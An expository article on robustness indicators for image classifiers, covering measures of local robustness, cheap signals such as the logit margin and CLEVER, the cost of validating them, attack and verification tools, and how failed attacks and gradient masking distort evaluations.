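# Robustness indicators: predicting where a classifier is fragile before testing it

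## Local robustness and the signals meant to predict it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and return the class with the highest one. A change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can sometimes change the label. How large the change must be depends on the picture, and some pictures keep their label under every small change. Searching for such changes around every input takes a great deal of computation, so researchers have looked for robustness indicators, which are quantities that take little computation and rise or fall with the network's stability around a given input.

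CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a photograph of a frog, which serves as the test seed. The pictures that can be made by changing each number by at most 0.03, just under 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, form a local region, or norm ball, centred on the seed. Every picture in the region still shows a frog, so if the classifier labels one of them "deer", that picture is an adversarial example.

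A norm measures the size of a change. The frog example uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A claim that a classifier is robust at some picture is incomplete unless it specifies the norm and the radius. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes both in what "robust" means, though according to the same text neither L∞ nor L2 is a perfect model of human perception.

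### Two measures that can disagree

Within such a region, "local robustness" can refer to either the proportion of the region that the classifier gets wrong or the distance from the seed to the nearest misclassified image.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use the share. For a local region η with true label y they define

R = ∫ I(x) p(x) dx, with the integral running over η.

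Here I(x) is 1 where the classifier returns y and 0 elsewhere, and p is a probability distribution over the region. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) had already used this kind of integral to measure robustness in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, where they call p the input model. If p is uniform, R is the proportion of the region that gets the right label. The failure share, 1 − R, is the probability that a point drawn from p gets the wrong label.

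R depends on the choice of p. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, draw the changes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an input consists of d numbers and d is large, nearly all the changed points lie at a Euclidean distance of about σ√d from the seed. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.01, that distance is about 0.55. Uniform draws from the frog's region also land far from the centre, so a small pocket of failures right beside the seed has little effect on either version of R.

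The input margin does register it. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define the margin as the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's label:

d(x) = inf { ‖δ‖ : label(x + δ) ≠ label(x) }.

A classifier's local robustness at an input is the largest radius around that input within which the label stays the same. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network with a reasonable amount of computation. An attack, an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, gives an upper bound, because the closest one it finds is at least as far away as the closest one that exists.

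A small example shows how far the two measures can come apart. Take inputs of ten numbers, let each number move by up to r in either direction, and draw points uniformly. Around seed A the label flips whenever the first number rises by more than r/2. Around seed B it flips only when all ten numbers rise by more than r/2. Under the L∞ norm both seeds have an input margin of r/2. But a random point raises any given number by more than r/2 one time in four, so seed A has a failure share of 1/4 and seed B has one of (1/4)¹⁰, roughly one in a million. Random noise upsets the classifier constantly at A and practically never at B, while an attacker who chooses the change needs the same size of change at both. (Under L2 the margins would differ too: 0.5r at A and about 1.6r at B.)

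Seeds with very different input margins can also have the same failure share. The share is zero for every correctly labelled seed whose margin exceeds r, so it cannot rank those seeds against each other.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Han and colleagues assign the worst case to security and the share to understanding and debugging a model. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate a small risk, and that the size of the smallest harmful change reveals little about how common harmful changes are. In practice, the two measures are correlated to some extent. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models over seven datasets and found that adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, generally improved both resistance to attack and the share of correct labels under random changes. Methods aimed only at the share gave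 up some resistance to attack. These results describe whole models, so they are only weak grounds for expecting a signal that tracks one measure region by region to track the other.

A smaller source of confusion is that Huang and colleagues count agreement with the true label, whereas Ngnawé and colleagues measure from the label the classifier gave the seed. If the classifier mislabels the seed and gives nearby inputs the same wrong label, R can be close to zero even though the input margin is large.

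### Choosing the radius

If r is too large, the region includes pictures that show something else, and a change of label for those pictures is not a failure. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) give the usual justification for a given value of r in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. For each training image in four image collections, they then measured the L∞ distance to its nearest neighbour with a different label. Huang and colleagues also use three of these collections in their experiments.

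| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance | Usual attack radius | Radius in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 | 0.03 |

The SVHN figure excludes three images, out of 73,257, that had conflicting labels or heavy noise. Huang and colleagues say they based their radii on the separation distance, but the values match the conventional attack radii and are well below half the measured separation. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the regions could be three times as wide before those around seeds of different classes began to touch, while on SVHN there is much less room to widen them.

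Yang and colleagues also prove that when classes are separated, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Their classifier gives every picture the label of the class closest to it. A picture less than r from some frog is more than r from every deer, because frogs and deer are at least 2r apart, so it gets the label "frog". Fragility at these radii therefore comes from how people train classifiers, not from the data.

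The argument is limited because the construction needs every possible image of each class, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Uncollected images of different classes might lie closer together than any that were measured. Also, most points in a region are not natural photographs, and they share the seed's true label only by convention, because they look the same as the seed to a person.

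A region can also be defined without a norm ball. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020) treats an image's natural variants as its neighbours and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. A pixel distance such as 0.03 does not describe this kind of neighbourhood, and r-separation does not help determine its size.

### Where prediction ends and testing begins

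In a paper published in a journal in 2023, Huang and colleagues define a local robustness indicator as auxiliary information that correlates strongly with R and can therefore help to predict it. The definition doesn't specify how strong the correlation must be, but in their experiments they use a rule of thumb that a Pearson correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1, is strong if its absolute value is above 0.6. Correlation is measured across many regions, so a signal can put a thousand seeds in roughly the right order and still be badly wrong about one of them.

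Taken literally, the definition would include the result of an attack, since a measurement of robustness correlates with robustness better than most things do. Later in the same paper, Huang and colleagues exclude such results by requiring the prediction to be made without testing or searching for adversarial examples, so that the whole testing budget remains for the tests.

The logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits, clearly qualifies as a robustness indicator because computing it requires running the classifier only once, on the seed, and on no other point in the region. The input gradient at the seed also qualifies. It is the rate at which the classifier's output or loss changes as each pixel value changes, and computing it takes one more backward pass.

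The estimator that Han and colleagues derive is also a prediction, although its output is an estimate of R itself. It replaces the classifier near the seed with a linear approximation, built from the logits and gradients at the seed, and calculates how much of the noise would cross the approximation's boundaries. With many classes, the calculation involves random sampling, but the classifier never runs on the samples, and the sampling space has one dimension fewer than there are classes (nine for CIFAR-10, instead of 3,072). The estimate goes wrong where the real boundary curves.

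Running the classifier on a few random neighbours and counting the wrong labels estimates R directly rather than predicting it. Han and colleagues report that, for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this estimate takes around 10,000 points per input to settle. Stopping after ten points gives a poor measurement, because with a failure share of 1%, all ten are labelled correctly about 90% of the time.

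CLEVER, a score from 2018, samples points near the seed without checking their labels. It uses the classifier's gradients at those points to estimate how steep the classifier can get in the region, and from that it estimates a lower bound on the input margin. CLEVER counts as an indicator because no step looks for a failure, though it takes a lot of computation. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026) summarise CLEVER, build on it and call it reliable in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*. Webb and colleagues had earlier objected that its estimates often exceed known upper bounds on the margin, which a true lower bound cannot do. CLEVER therefore can't serve as a certificate, meaning a proof that no point within a stated distance changes the label. An indicator only has to rank seeds well, and the objection doesn't settle whether CLEVER does.

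Even a short attack is a search for an adversarial example. Xu and colleagues mention a training method that uses the number of attack steps needed to change an image's label as an indicator of how much weight the image should get. This number may well correlate with the input margin, but obtaining it means finding an adversarial example, which already settles whether the region contains one. The difference between an indicator and a test can be small. A one-step attack computes the input gradient at the seed, moves every pixel value by r in the direction that raises the loss, and checks the label at the new point. The gradient alone is an indicator, but checking the label, which takes one more run of the classifier, makes the computation a test.

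Xu and colleagues, who study attacks that make people vanish from an object detector's output, require their estimate to come from the clean image before any attack begins to optimise. Huang and colleagues also count sampling random neighbours as part of the test budget, because it looks for adversarial examples even though it involves no optimisation. Their criterion is more useful to someone deciding what to test, since that person wants to save the test budget. In practice, the check is whether anyone has read the classifier's label at a point of the region other than the seed. Compute needs to be measured separately, because CLEVER passes this check and a one-step attack, which can take far less compute, fails it.

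### Scores for regions and scores for models

Some scores need no attack and correlate with robustness, and are still no help in choosing between two test seeds. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose one. They run a classifier on ordinary test images and take a vector of features for each image from a late layer of the network. Averaging the vectors of all images that received the same label gives a centre for each class. IntraD is the average distance from the images to the centre of their own class, and InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the mean of those centres. The score is

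RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD).

It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the classes form tight clusters far apart. For example, it is 0.6 when InterD is 10 and IntraD is 4.

Song and colleagues ranked about six network designs on each of their image datasets by how well they withstood four attacks, and RDI increased in the same order. Computing RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for an evaluation with projected gradient descent, a standard multi-step attack. This saves considerable time when ranking models, although about six models per dataset is a small sample. The attacks also used radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, about three times the values in the table above, and a ranking at one radius may not hold at another.

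However, the correlation is across models, and every input to a given model shares a single RDI value. A region-level indicator needs a correlation across inputs within a single model, and neither correlation implies the other. A classifier can rank highest on RDI and still have a few very fragile regions, because IntraD averages over all the images. Ngnawé and colleagues make a similar point about robust accuracy, the proportion of a test set on which a classifier withstands attack. Robust accuracy describes the model, and finding out whether the classifier withstands attack on a new input would typically require running the attack again.

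*OTI* (2026) proposes a score, computed from the image alone, for how easy that image is to attack. Such a score distinguishes between seeds, but it gives an image the same value for every classifier, so it cannot show when adversarial training has made the region around that image more robust.

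## The paradox of knowing a region's robustness before testing it

A tester looking for adversarial examples has to decide which regions to search, and the obvious way to learn which ones are worth searching is to search them. Huang and colleagues describe this as a potential paradox. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The budget covers only some of the candidate regions, so the tester should spend it on fragile ones, where a search is more likely to find a failure.
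2. Choosing the fragile regions requires knowing how robust each candidate is.
3. Finding out how robust a region is usually means sampling it for adversarial examples and passing the results to a statistical estimator.
4. That sampling draws on the same budget as the tests.

The tester has then spent the budget before choosing where to spend it.

Measuring a region's robustness takes more computation than searching the region once for a failure. A search can stop at the first adversarial example, while an estimate of the failure share has to continue until the count settles. This is a practical problem rather than a logical contradiction, and the effort isn't entirely wasted, because measurement can also find failures. Measuring the input margin has the same problem, because a verifier, a program that looks for certificates, checks one distance at a time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification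 via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the standard procedure as running a verifier repeatedly, typically in a binary search over distances. Locating a margin between 0 and 0.1 to within 0.001, the precision in that paper's experiments, would take seven runs. The paper's method reuses work from earlier runs and was 1.3 times faster on average over 1,000 MNIST images, so each image would still take as long as five or six ordinary runs.

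The paradox arises only if knowing a region's robustness requires measuring it. A tester can do better than random choice with much less information, and Huang and colleagues propose using an indicator instead. Computing an indicator such as the logit margin for 10,000 seeds takes 10,000 runs of the classifier, about as many as Han and colleagues needed to estimate the share of failures around a single input.

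### Origins in operational testing

Several of the same researchers had met the problem a year earlier in operational testing, the branch of software engineering that tests a program on the inputs its users are likely to supply. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that about a third of the bugs in some conventional software would take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. A tester with a limited budget is better off ignoring such bugs, so the researchers want tests on inputs that users often supply and on which the classifier is likely to fail. An operational profile, a probability distribution over future inputs, describes how often inputs occur. Finding seeds that also lie in what they call the "buggy area" of the input space was still a research question. Huang and colleagues later answered it by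 ranking seeds on a robustness indicator multiplied by the probability of use.

A tester can choose regions solely by how often users are likely to visit them. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided a compressed version of the input space into cells, ranked the cells by operational probability and measured robustness only in the most probable ones. This avoids the paradox, because estimating a cell's operational probability doesn't require testing the cell. But it doesn't direct the tester towards failures, and it is slow. They measured 170,000 cells for MNIST at 0.43 seconds each and 23,000 for CIFAR-10 at 6.74 seconds each, or about 20 and 43 hours. They list sampling small regions efficiently and without bias as an unsolved difficulty.

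The same circularity appears in older work on sampling, where labels are scarce. Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, give the example of a hospital that wants to know how accurate a classifier it bought is on its own scans, when finding a scan's true label may require a biopsy. The hospital can group the scans by the classifier's confidence and sample from each group. It gets the most precise estimate by taking more scans from groups in which the classifier is right on some and wrong on others, but it needs labels to know how mixed a group is. Li and colleagues say that the best allocation has to come from experience and pilot experiments, which are small measurements meant to improve how the remaining labels are allocated.

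In sampling theory, easily obtained information that guides such choices is called auxiliary information, the term Huang and colleagues use in defining an indicator. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method that uses this information to look for failures. DeepEST picks its first input at random. It then uses an auxiliary variable to pick each input with probability 0.8 and picks at random otherwise, so that it can leave a cluster with few failures. The auxiliary variable is the classifier's confidence, the input's distance from the training data, or a combination of the two. DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many misclassified inputs as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests. It also corrects its accuracy estimate for the uneven sampling. A tester who searches only suspicious regions needs a similar correction before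 reporting a failure rate for the whole population.

The older auxiliary variables don't work for regions, though. They help predict whether the classifier mislabels an input, not whether small changes to a correctly labelled input cause failures. Huang and colleagues tried choosing seeds with a distance measure from DeepEST and with DeepGini, which scores the classifier's uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the average logarithm of the failure share was −14.3 and −14.8 for these seeds, compared with −13.8 for random ones, so the chosen regions were if anything slightly less fragile.

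### Evidence that fragility is uneven

Choosing regions carefully is pointless if they are all about equally fragile. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence that they differ. The study took 1,000 MNIST images that two small networks classified correctly and generated 10,000 random variants of each, changing every pixel by up to 0.15. This random search found failures around 194 images on one network and 178 on the other, and found no failures around the remaining four-fifths.

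These counts don't quite prove that failures are concentrated in certain regions, because very rare failures spread evenly over all the regions would also leave most seeds with no failures. But with an even spread, about nine in ten of the affected seeds would have had exactly one failure in 10,000 tries. Ma and colleagues report that random testing often found quite a number of failures around the same seed, which an even spread can't explain.

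Of the 266 seeds with a failure on at least one network, 106 had failures on both. Chance alone would give about 35, so fragility depends partly on the image. It also depends on the network. A tester who reused one network's list of fragile seeds on the other would have missed 40% to 45% of the second network's fragile seeds.

Random search provides little information about input margins. Ma and colleagues took 50 of the seeds around which it had found no adversarial examples on either network. They generated tests by solving for small input changes that would switch particular combinations of neurons on or off. When the tests covered all layers, about a tenth were adversarial examples. A directed search could therefore find failures in these regions even though their failure share was low.

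Bosman, Berger and colleagues later used a verifier to estimate the margins themselves in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025). For 11 of 12 MNIST networks, the margins were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of large values. Most of the adversarially trained networks in the study did not follow that pattern. Such a distribution gives the proportion of inputs that are fragile at a given radius, but a tester still needs an indicator to identify them.

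### The cost of checking the indicator

An obvious objection to predicting robustness to save tests is that somebody must first measure regions to find out whether an indicator correlates with robustness at all. To validate their two indicators, Huang and colleagues measured the local robustness of 1,000 random regions per dataset, while most of their later comparisons used only 100 test seeds.

So the tester still has to measure robustness, but only in a sample of regions. The following invented figures show how to work out whether this is practical. Suppose a tester has 10,000 regions, of which a proportion b = 5% are fragile, and can run B = 500 searches. One search of a fragile region always finds a failure, so searching 500 random regions finds 25 fragile ones on average. Now suppose that a proportion p = 40% of the regions flagged by an indicator are fragile. If the indicator takes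 no effort to compute and needs no validation, searching 500 flagged regions finds 200 fragile ones on average.

Now let the measurement of one region for validation cost k = 5 searches, and let it also reveal whether the region is fragile. If the tester measures c random regions first, the expected number of fragile regions found is

bc + p(B − kc).

This beats random choice, which finds bB, as long as

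c < B(p − b) / (kp − b) = 500 × 0.35 / 1.95 ≈ 89.7.

Validation therefore pays for up to 89 regions.

| How the tester spends 500 searches | Fragile regions found, on average |
|---|---|
| Measure 100 random regions | 5 |
| Search 500 random regions | 25 |
| Search 500 flagged regions | 200 |
| Measure 20 random regions, then search 400 flagged ones | 161 |
| Measure 89 random regions, then search 55 flagged ones | 26 |

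The row with 100 measurements shows the paradox, because the tester runs out of budget after measuring 1% of the regions and does worse than someone choosing at random. The limit of 89 measurements is only the break-even point, and measuring fewer is better because each measured region reduces the expected total by 1.95. Measuring 1,000 regions, as Huang and colleagues did, would take 5,000 searches at the same rate and would be worthwhile only with a budget above about 5,570. Their measurements make more sense as research that other testers can reuse.

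The formula also overstates how many extra searches validation needs, because a tester can check the indicator with searches that are already part of the test. Suppose the tester begins with 20 regions drawn at random from the flagged ones. About eight will be fragile if the indicator works as supposed, and about one if flagged regions are no more fragile than the rest. A tester who continues with flagged regions after finding at least four fragile ones, and otherwise switches to random choice, will make the wrong decision less than 2% of the time in either case. If the indicator is worthless, the tester still finds 25 fragile regions on average, the same as with random choice throughout. The tester does worse than random choice only if the indicator favours robust regions, and checking after 20 searches limits the loss. DeepEST is similar in that each result affects where it searches next.

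This check does not show how many fragile regions the indicator missed. In the example, 300 fragile regions lie outside the 500 it flagged. These misses matter little to someone collecting failures, but they matter a great deal to someone who wants to approve regions without testing them. That requires a calibrated proxy certificate, which is a guarantee based on a signal checked against measured regions.

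### Whether the correlation carries over

The calculation makes several assumptions that will not hold exactly in real testing. Searches sometimes miss failures in fragile regions. The proportion of fragile regions will usually fall as the tester moves down a ranked list, so a check on the top 20 would make the indicator look better than it is. The most important assumption is that the relation between indicator and robustness in the measured regions also holds in the untested ones. Ordinary sampling theory supports this if the measured regions are a random sample from the same pool of images and the network stays the same, but not if the network or the images change.

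Retraining a network can greatly change the proportion of fragile regions, b in the formula, even when accuracy hardly moves. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training. All reached at least 99.4% accuracy. At an L∞ distance of 0.007, a verifier certified 54% of 100 test images on average, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between networks.

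Le and Cao also checked whether networks that did well on 50 of the images did well on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.97 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on photographs of the surface of Mars, which the networks sorted by whether they contained frost. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.8, and Le and Cao were comparing whole networks, not testing an indicator. The result is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from one set of inputs to another, but it is not strong evidence that indicators fail to generalize.

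Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions of margins for training and test images, which is somewhat encouraging for predictions about new images. Predictions about a new network seem less reliable. Margins for the same image generally correlated strongly across networks, though less so for test images, but some images that one network misclassified after a small change needed a much larger change before another network misclassified them.

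A signal can also lose its value in the conditions that make testing necessary. Li and colleagues found that confidence was a very good guide for sampling when the classifier fitted the data it met in use, and a much poorer one when the fit was bad. A hospital runs the test because it doesn't know how good the fit is. A tester who borrows an indicator validated on someone else's network is similarly unsure whether it will work on their own, and running 20 searches among the flagged regions is a precaution that takes little effort.

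## How a signal is checked against measured robustness

To validate a robustness indicator, a researcher draws a random sample of seeds from images the network did not see in training and computes the signal for each one. The researcher then measures the robustness of the region around each seed with a separate tool and compares the two lists. Repeating this on several trained networks shows whether any agreement depended on one network.

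Huang and colleagues repeated their 1,000-region check on ten networks of the same design per dataset, trained from different random starting weights. This shows how much the result depends on chance in training. On one dataset, the correlation for one signal had a standard deviation of 0.11 across the ten networks. Ngnawé and colleagues used all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They tested 32 adversarially trained networks, most of them from a public collection, which shows whether the signal still works when the architecture or training method changes.

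### Tools for measuring a region

Counting wrong labels among random neighbours is hopeless when the failure share is one in a billion. The estimator of Webb and colleagues, called adaptive multi-level splitting, reaches such small shares by multiplying larger probabilities together. It gives every point a score, the highest rival logit minus the logit of the seed's label, so a score of zero or more means a failure. It then works in rounds:

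1. Draw N random points from the region and find the score that the top tenth of them reach.
2. Discard the other nine tenths and refill the sample with copies of the survivors.
3. Move each copy by M small random steps, refusing any step that takes its score below the level just found.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the final round multiplies it by the proportion of points that fail. After seven full rounds and a final round in which 30% of the points fail, the estimate is 0.1⁷ × 0.3, or 3 in 100 million.

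Webb and colleagues tried this on a small network with only six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 500 properties that formal verification had already settled. The network could violate 172 of them, and the estimator found a violation of each. It returned zero for the other 328, and typically took about three seconds per property. Plain random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172 even with 10 billion points. On images, the estimator agreed with plain sampling wherever plain sampling was feasible, but CIFAR-10 needed more steps per round than MNIST. With 10,000 points and 1,000 steps, one round takes ten million runs of the classifier. Zhang and colleagues note that later estimators with access to the network's internals are more efficient.

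If the true failure share were zero, the rounds would never end, so the estimator stops at a preset floor and returns zero. Webb and colleagues warn that it can miss adversarial examples whose total probability is below the floor, so a result of zero does not show that the input margin exceeds the radius.

For the input margin, researchers often use an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, introduced one called FAB. At each step FAB treats the network as linear around the current point x. If f_c is the logit of the seed's class and f_l that of a rival class, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

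|f_l(x) − f_c(x)| / ‖∇f_l(x) − ∇f_c(x)‖_q.

The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change, so for L∞ changes it is the sum of absolute values. FAB picks the rival class with the smallest distance and moves to the estimated boundary while staying close to the seed. Whenever the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the seed and continues searching for a closer failure.

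The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the input margin, and it can be loose. Croce and Hein compared attacks in 30 combinations of network and L∞ radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10. FAB with 100 restarts gave the lowest robust accuracy in 17 of them, but in its worst case the accuracy it gave was 17.1 percentage points higher than the best attack's. *AttackBench* (2024) ran 102 attack implementations in 815 experiments, and none reached 100% on its optimality score. Running several attacks and keeping the shortest distance for each image is a sensible precaution, since the smallest of several upper bounds is still an upper bound.

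AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, searches at one fixed radius. Croce and Hein (2020) built it from two versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, plus FAB and Square Attack, which uses no gradients (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). A region counts as fragile if any of the four finds an adversarial example. On more than 50 networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 networks the drop was more than 10%. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds every adversarial example. It also can't rank the seeds for which it finds none.

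Ngnawé and colleagues measured margins with FAB and cross-checked them with AutoAttack. At a radius of 8/255, the proportion of images counted as robust differed between the two tools by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100. These small differences support the totals, but the tools could still disagree about which images are robust. The cross-check is also not fully independent, because AutoAttack includes a version of FAB.

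The distance a verifier certifies is a lower bound on the input margin, and the distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound, so using both gives a range that contains the true value. If one seed's margin lies between 0.010 and 0.012 and another's between 0.015 and 0.020, the second is certainly larger, but if the ranges overlap, the order is uncertain. Given enough time, a complete verifier either certifies a region as robust or finds an adversarial example in it. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit for complete verifiers at about 100,000 activations, the outputs of individual neurons. Incomplete verifiers are faster but fail to certify some robust regions.

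| Tool | Result for one region | Typical error | Uses gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-level splitting | Failure share | Returns zero when failures are too rare | No |
| FAB | Distance to the nearest failure found | Distance too large | Yes |
| AutoAttack | Failure found or not, at one radius | Misses a failure | Three of its four attacks |
| Complete verifier | Certificate or failure, at one radius | Runs out of time | Not required |
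| Incomplete verifier | Certificate or no answer | No certificate for a robust region | Not required |

### Scoring the agreement

With a signal value s and a measurement m for every seed, the most familiar statistic is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(s − s̄)(m − m̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(m − m̄)²],

where s̄ and m̄ are the averages and each sum runs over the seeds. It is 1 or −1 when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. Failure shares span dozens of orders of magnitude, so a few large ones would dominate the raw coefficient. Huang and colleagues worked on logarithmic scales, which avoids this.

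The Kendall rank correlation uses only the order. Take every pair of seeds, and let C be the number of pairs that the signal and the measurement put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. With n seeds and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

A value of 0.6 means that the signal orders 80% of the pairs correctly.

Other statistics require a radius, which divides the seeds into fragile and robust ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen fragile seed has a more suspicious signal value than a randomly chosen robust one. A useless signal scores 0.5. The false positive rate at 95% detection is the proportion of robust seeds flagged by a threshold that flags 95% of the fragile ones. The most direct figure for a tester is the gain in attack success, which is an attack's success rate on flagged seeds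 divided by its success rate on randomly chosen ones.

These statistics can lead to different conclusions about the same signal. Suppose five regions have input margins of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. One signal gives them the ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, where rank 1 is the most suspicious, and another gives them 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Each puts two of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so both have a Kendall value of (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If a tester can search only two regions, the first signal leads to the two most fragile, while the second leads to the regions with margins 2 and 3 and misses the most fragile one.

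| Statistic | Ranks 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | Ranks 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pearson, ranks against margins | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| AUROC at radius 2.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, radius 2.5 | 0% | 33% |
| Gain from attacking the top two, radius 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| AUROC at radius 4.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, radius 4.5 | 100% | 0% |

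At a radius of 2.5, the first signal is better on every measure that uses a radius. At 4.5, where only the last region is robust, the second signal can flag every fragile region without also flagging the robust one, but the first can't. A single correlation doesn't show that the better signal depends on the radius, so a study should also report the statistic that matches the intended use, at the intended radius.

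The same thing happens with real networks. On the two networks where the logit margin worked worst, Ngnawé and colleagues found false positive rates of about 83% at 95% detection, but AUROC values of 0.83 and 0.67. The signal would be of little use on either network for approving regions without testing them, but someone who only wants a better-than-random list of seeds to attack would do noticeably better on the network with the higher AUROC.

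### Failed attacks

When an attack misses an adversarial example that exists, the comparison counts the region as robust. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) examined how often this happens and why. Their indicators are warning signs about an attack, unlike robustness indicators, which concern a region. The researchers repeated earlier evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then fixed the attack.

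| Defence | Robust accuracy, original attack | After repair | Main fault in the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | Gradients vanished numerically |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% | Gradients were too noisy to follow |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 0% | Gradients were too noisy to follow |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 48% | 0% | Only ten steps |
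| Detector against adversarial examples | 77% | 1% | Stopped before converging |
| JPEG compression of the input | 74% | 1% | Attacked a copy without the compression |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | Stopped before converging |

Pintor and colleagues propose six warning signs that a program can check:

- The input gradient is zero or can't be computed.
- The loss varies by 10% or more among points very close to the seed.
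- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later point that is not one.
- The loss was still improving by at least 1% over the last ten steps.
- The attack fooled a substitute network but not the real one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Four widely used software libraries had the third fault in their versions of projected gradient descent. The last sign is informative because an unlimited change can turn any image into a picture of another class, so if the attack still fails, the attack itself must be faulty.

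A researcher validating a signal can record these signs for each seed and repeat the attack where one appears. Recording them only for the whole network would be less useful, because the result of checking a region-level signal depends on which seeds have wrong measurements. If attacks fail on seeds at random, the errors usually weaken the correlation and make a good signal look worse than it is.

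Established networks are affected too. Pintor and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's component attacks on six recently published robust networks. Even with no limit on how much they could change an image, the attacks failed on two to five of ten sample images for five of the networks, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that these evaluations are unreliable, though ten images is a small sample and the result doesn't show how far the robust accuracies would fall. They add that an attack with no warning signs may still be weaker than some other attack.

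*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to how the attack is configured and implemented. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, describes gradient masking, where a network's gradients hide its weaknesses from an attack, as an open problem with no unified procedure for all settings. It also cites work that attributes overestimated robustness under TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, to masking caused by the training settings. This matters because researchers most often check signals for the input margin on adversarially trained networks.

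### Shared blind spots

Attack failures do more damage when they depend on the same quantity as the signal, because they can then create a correlation that isn't there. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the loss that projected gradient descent usually tries to raise, provides an example. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of this loss with respect to the input is

−(1 − p)(∇z_y − ∇z_o),

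where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, and z_y and z_o are the logits of the correct and the other class. If the logit margin is m, then 1 − p is about e⁻ᵐ once m is more than a few units. At m = 5 this factor is 0.0067. Multiplying every logit by six changes no label and moves no boundary, but it raises m to 30 and shrinks the loss gradient by a factor of about ten billion. With a large enough multiplier, computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero.

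Suppose a researcher proposes the size of this gradient as a signal and measures robustness with projected gradient descent on the same loss. On images where the classifier is extremely confident, the signal is tiny, which suggests robustness, and the attack fails because it has no direction to follow. On less confident images, the gradient is larger and the attack succeeds. The signal could therefore correlate strongly with measured robustness even if every region were equally fragile.

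Croce and Hein give a case in which nearly all the measurements were wrong. A CIFAR-10 network from another group had a robust accuracy of 90.2% under projected gradient descent. Dividing the logits by a million, which doesn't change any of the network's decisions, reduced this to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. Under the FAB attack, which is unaffected by the scale of the logits, it was 0.3%.

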